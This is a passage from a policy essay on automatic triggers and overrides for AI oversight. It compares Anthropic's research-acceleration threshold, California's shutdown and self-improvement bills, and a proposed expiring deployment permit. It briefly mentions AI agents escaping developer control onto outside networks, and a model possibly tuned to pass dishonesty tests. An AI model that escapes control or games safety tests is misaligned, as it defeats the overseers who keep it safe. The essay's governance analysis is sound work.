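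An automatic trigger may have made matters worse in China's stock market in January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The system began on January 4 and closed the market that afternoon. On January 7 it closed the market within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

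The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart. Once prices fell 5%, anyone who wanted to sell had a strong reason to do so before the market closed, and that selling pushed the fall towards 7%. The market might have fallen sharply anyway, because investors were already worried about the economy and the currency.

American stock exchanges use a similar system with thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%, and only the last closes the market for the day. In March 2020 it halted trading four times, for 15 minutes each time, and prices never fell to the second threshold. The exchanges kept their system, but China's regulators were probably right to withdraw theirs, so an override does not always mean that a rule has failed.

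### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets it if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, with two years' worth at the earlier pace happening in one, and if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. On November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its planned IPO, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models.

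Letting an expectation count is a sensible answer to the problem bank regulators had. By the time a test shows that models are improving faster, the research that caused the improvement is finished. In an earlier amendment, on November 2, Anthropic acknowledged that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on unusually deep access. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the evaluators analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. The evaluators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found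 most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Zinner notes that the withheld material included forecasts for future models, which a reader would need to judge the company's announcement.

In the earlier dispute over the same threshold, Anthropic had reported in August that research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version of that report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the result depended on who judged it.

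Anthropic also writes the threshold. It clarified the definition in April, and the contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) list another update by August. No outsider had to agree to either change, though both may have been improvements.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to pause, since the company had dropped that commitment in February. Under the version of the policy that GovAI reviewed, reaching it committed Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on its own safety roadmap. According to Zinner, the company's plans at this stage include recording critical AI development work, using AI to look for threats from human and AI insiders, doing ambitious security research, and systematically testing whether its models behave as intended. Anthropic has more demanding recommendations for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

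The company had already finished one of the planned tasks, which was to develop an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company judged this goal complete on October 6 and removed it from the roadmap on October 19, three weeks before it announced that it had met the threshold. Finishing safety work early is good, but promising to pursue a goal when a trigger is met adds little if the company is already working towards it.

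By November 12, Anthropic had said that it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic still deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met when the evidence was uncertain. The declaration may have appeared in a share offering partly because investors can sue over misleading statements there. The threat of lawsuits is useful for encouraging disclosure, but it doesn't give anyone the power to make the company slow down.

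### California's proposals

California may take some of these decisions away from companies. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order in September 2026 that revived the idea of an AI "kill switch", part of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, call for mandatory independent testing and for the state to set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.

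According to the Governor of California's summary, companies would also need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

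State standards and independent testing would fix a serious weakness of company frameworks, which is that the company chooses the threshold and measures itself against it. But the shutdown power would require an official to decide that there was an emergency and issue an order, so the proposal creates a powerful objector rather than an automatic trigger.

There is a good case for leaving that decision to a person. Many of the 80 or more incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents may have been minor. A rule that shut down every model involved would soon lose support, especially if hospitals or emergency services used the models. But an official can hesitate while an incident gets worse. A compromise would be to suspend a model automatically for 72 hours after a confirmed escape onto an outside network, and require the official to decide within that time whether to extend it.

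On December 7 California lawmakers introduced bills along these lines. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans. One bill, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes as setting "speed limits", is the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. State senator Josh Becker introduced it with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives enough detail to compare it with Anthropic's policy:

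| Part of the trigger | Anthropic's research threshold | Keeping Human Control of AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Thing measured | How much faster AI progress has become, and why | Share of computing power spent on recursive self-improvement |
| Threshold | A doubling, observed or expected | A cap that the state reviews every quarter |
| Who measures | Anthropic | The company, with independent evaluators checking its monthly reports |
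| Consequence | Work on Anthropic's own safety goals, and further reports | The company must keep its spending of computing power under the cap |
| Who may override | Anthropic, by amending its policy | California's Office of Emergency Services, by changing the cap |

Computing power is easier to measure than the pace of research, but a company could still game a cap on the share it uses for self-improvement. Under a 10% cap, a company with a million chips could use 100,000 of them for self-improvement, and 200,000 if it doubled its chips. It could also label some of the work as ordinary software engineering, and an evaluator might have trouble proving otherwise.

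The bill would also make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. That is closer to an automatic trigger, because the company has to wait even if no one examines the model and orders a delay. Both rules would still need an enforcer if a company ignored them. The agency that would adjust them would also need more technical staff and perhaps a less cautious reading of its powers, since its deputy director testified that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold.

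Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest. That focuses the rules on the companies where self-improvement is most likely to matter, but someone will have to rank the labs by speed. A company that expects to come fifth would have a reason to look slower than it is.

### A permission that expires

British law requires most cars more than three years old to pass an inspection every year. When a car's certificate runs out, its owner can't legally drive it on the road, even if nobody has complained. The owner has to act to keep the permission, and loses it by delaying.

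A framework law could treat AI models in the same way. A company would get permission to deploy a model, including for large-scale use by its own staff, once it had filed a complete risk assessment. The permission would last 180 days, because users find new uses for a model and developers give it new tools. To renew it, the company would have to file an updated assessment by a fixed date. If it didn't, the following would happen:

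| Days since permission began | Situation if the company has filed no complete assessment |
|---|---|
| 150 | The filing deadline passes, and the company can't add customers or new internal uses |
| 180 | Permission expires, and all use ends except by hospitals and other essential services |
| 210 | Essential services must stop using the model too |

A state registrar would check each filing against a published list: the required tests, their results, the safeguards in place, and signatures from a senior executive and an independent evaluator. The registrar would only have to judge whether the filing was complete, not whether the model was safe. A public register would show every model's expiry date.

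The *Campbell* case shows why the law must also say who can enforce the expiry. The law could bar cloud companies from running an unregistered model and impose daily fines that build up without a separate decision on each one. It could also give designated nonprofits standing in state court to ask for an order confirming that permission had expired. Someone might still have to go to court, but the case would be about a date on a register, which is much easier to prove than a breach of a vague safety promise.

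Under this design, if the list had required risk tiers, the registrar would have rejected OpenAI's file for lacking them, and OpenAI would have had to supply them or lose permission. Under SB 53, the company could release three models while critics argued about what its framework meant.

A company could respond by filing a long document full of weak tests. It could also tune a model to pass the required tests without making it much safer, as xAI may have done to meet its own limit on dishonesty. A completeness check wouldn't catch either. The best remedy is to have state-assigned evaluators repeat some of the tests at random, and to suspend permission if the filed results were false. Suppose the state retests one filing in five and always catches a false one, and the suspension also cancels the company's gain. The earlier condition for a bad bet was pL > (1 − p)G, so with p at 0.2, the loss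 has to be more than four times the gain. If skipping a test saves $5 million and the model earns $2 million a day, a suspension of more than ten days would be enough.

Retesting also requires knowing which model the company is running. Google and its critics disagreed about this after the Deep Think update. Each filing should therefore include a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, and a material change to the model or its tools should require a new filing.

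A false alarm would be harmful if it took a popular model offline because someone uploaded the wrong file, but false alarms should be rarer here than with a trigger based on a model's abilities. Suppose 5 models in 100 are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models but also 10% of safe ones. On average, it would flag 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Whether a company has filed a document is much easier to check, and the company can prevent the alarm by filing early. It also has the 30 days between the deadline and the expiry to correct a mistake. Spacing out the stages also avoids the rush that two nearby thresholds may have caused in China, although some customers would probably start looking for another supplier at day 150.

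The list of required tests will go out of date, perhaps within months. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* warns that rules made too early can entrench policies that don't work, while rules made too late leave people exposed. The state could reduce the problem by reviewing the list every quarter, as Becker's bill would do with its caps. It could add a test after a short notice period but would need the agreement of an independent scientific panel to remove one. If a review came late, the old list would stay in force, since letting it expire would leave companies with nothing to file. Each company would also have to describe any serious danger it knew about that the listed tests didn't cover, though this would not catch a danger that nobody had thought of.

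Routine overrides are the most serious threat, as the pay-as-you-go law shows. If millions of people used a model every day, a governor would face strong pressure to extend its permission, and the company might count on that pressure. A rule could allow one 30-day extension, with published reasons, and require the scientific panel's consent for any further extension. The panel would have to include people willing to let a model go offline, because Congress's experience suggests that requiring a second person's approval adds little if both people fear the consequence of refusing.

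A mild first consequence would also be easier to enforce. Losing new customers for a month would hurt a company without cutting off anyone who already relied on its model, so officials would have less reason to intervene. A legislature could still pass a law to rescue a company that let its permission expire, as Congress does when it cancels the Medicare cuts. No trigger can prevent that, but legislators would at least have to vote for the exemption in public.
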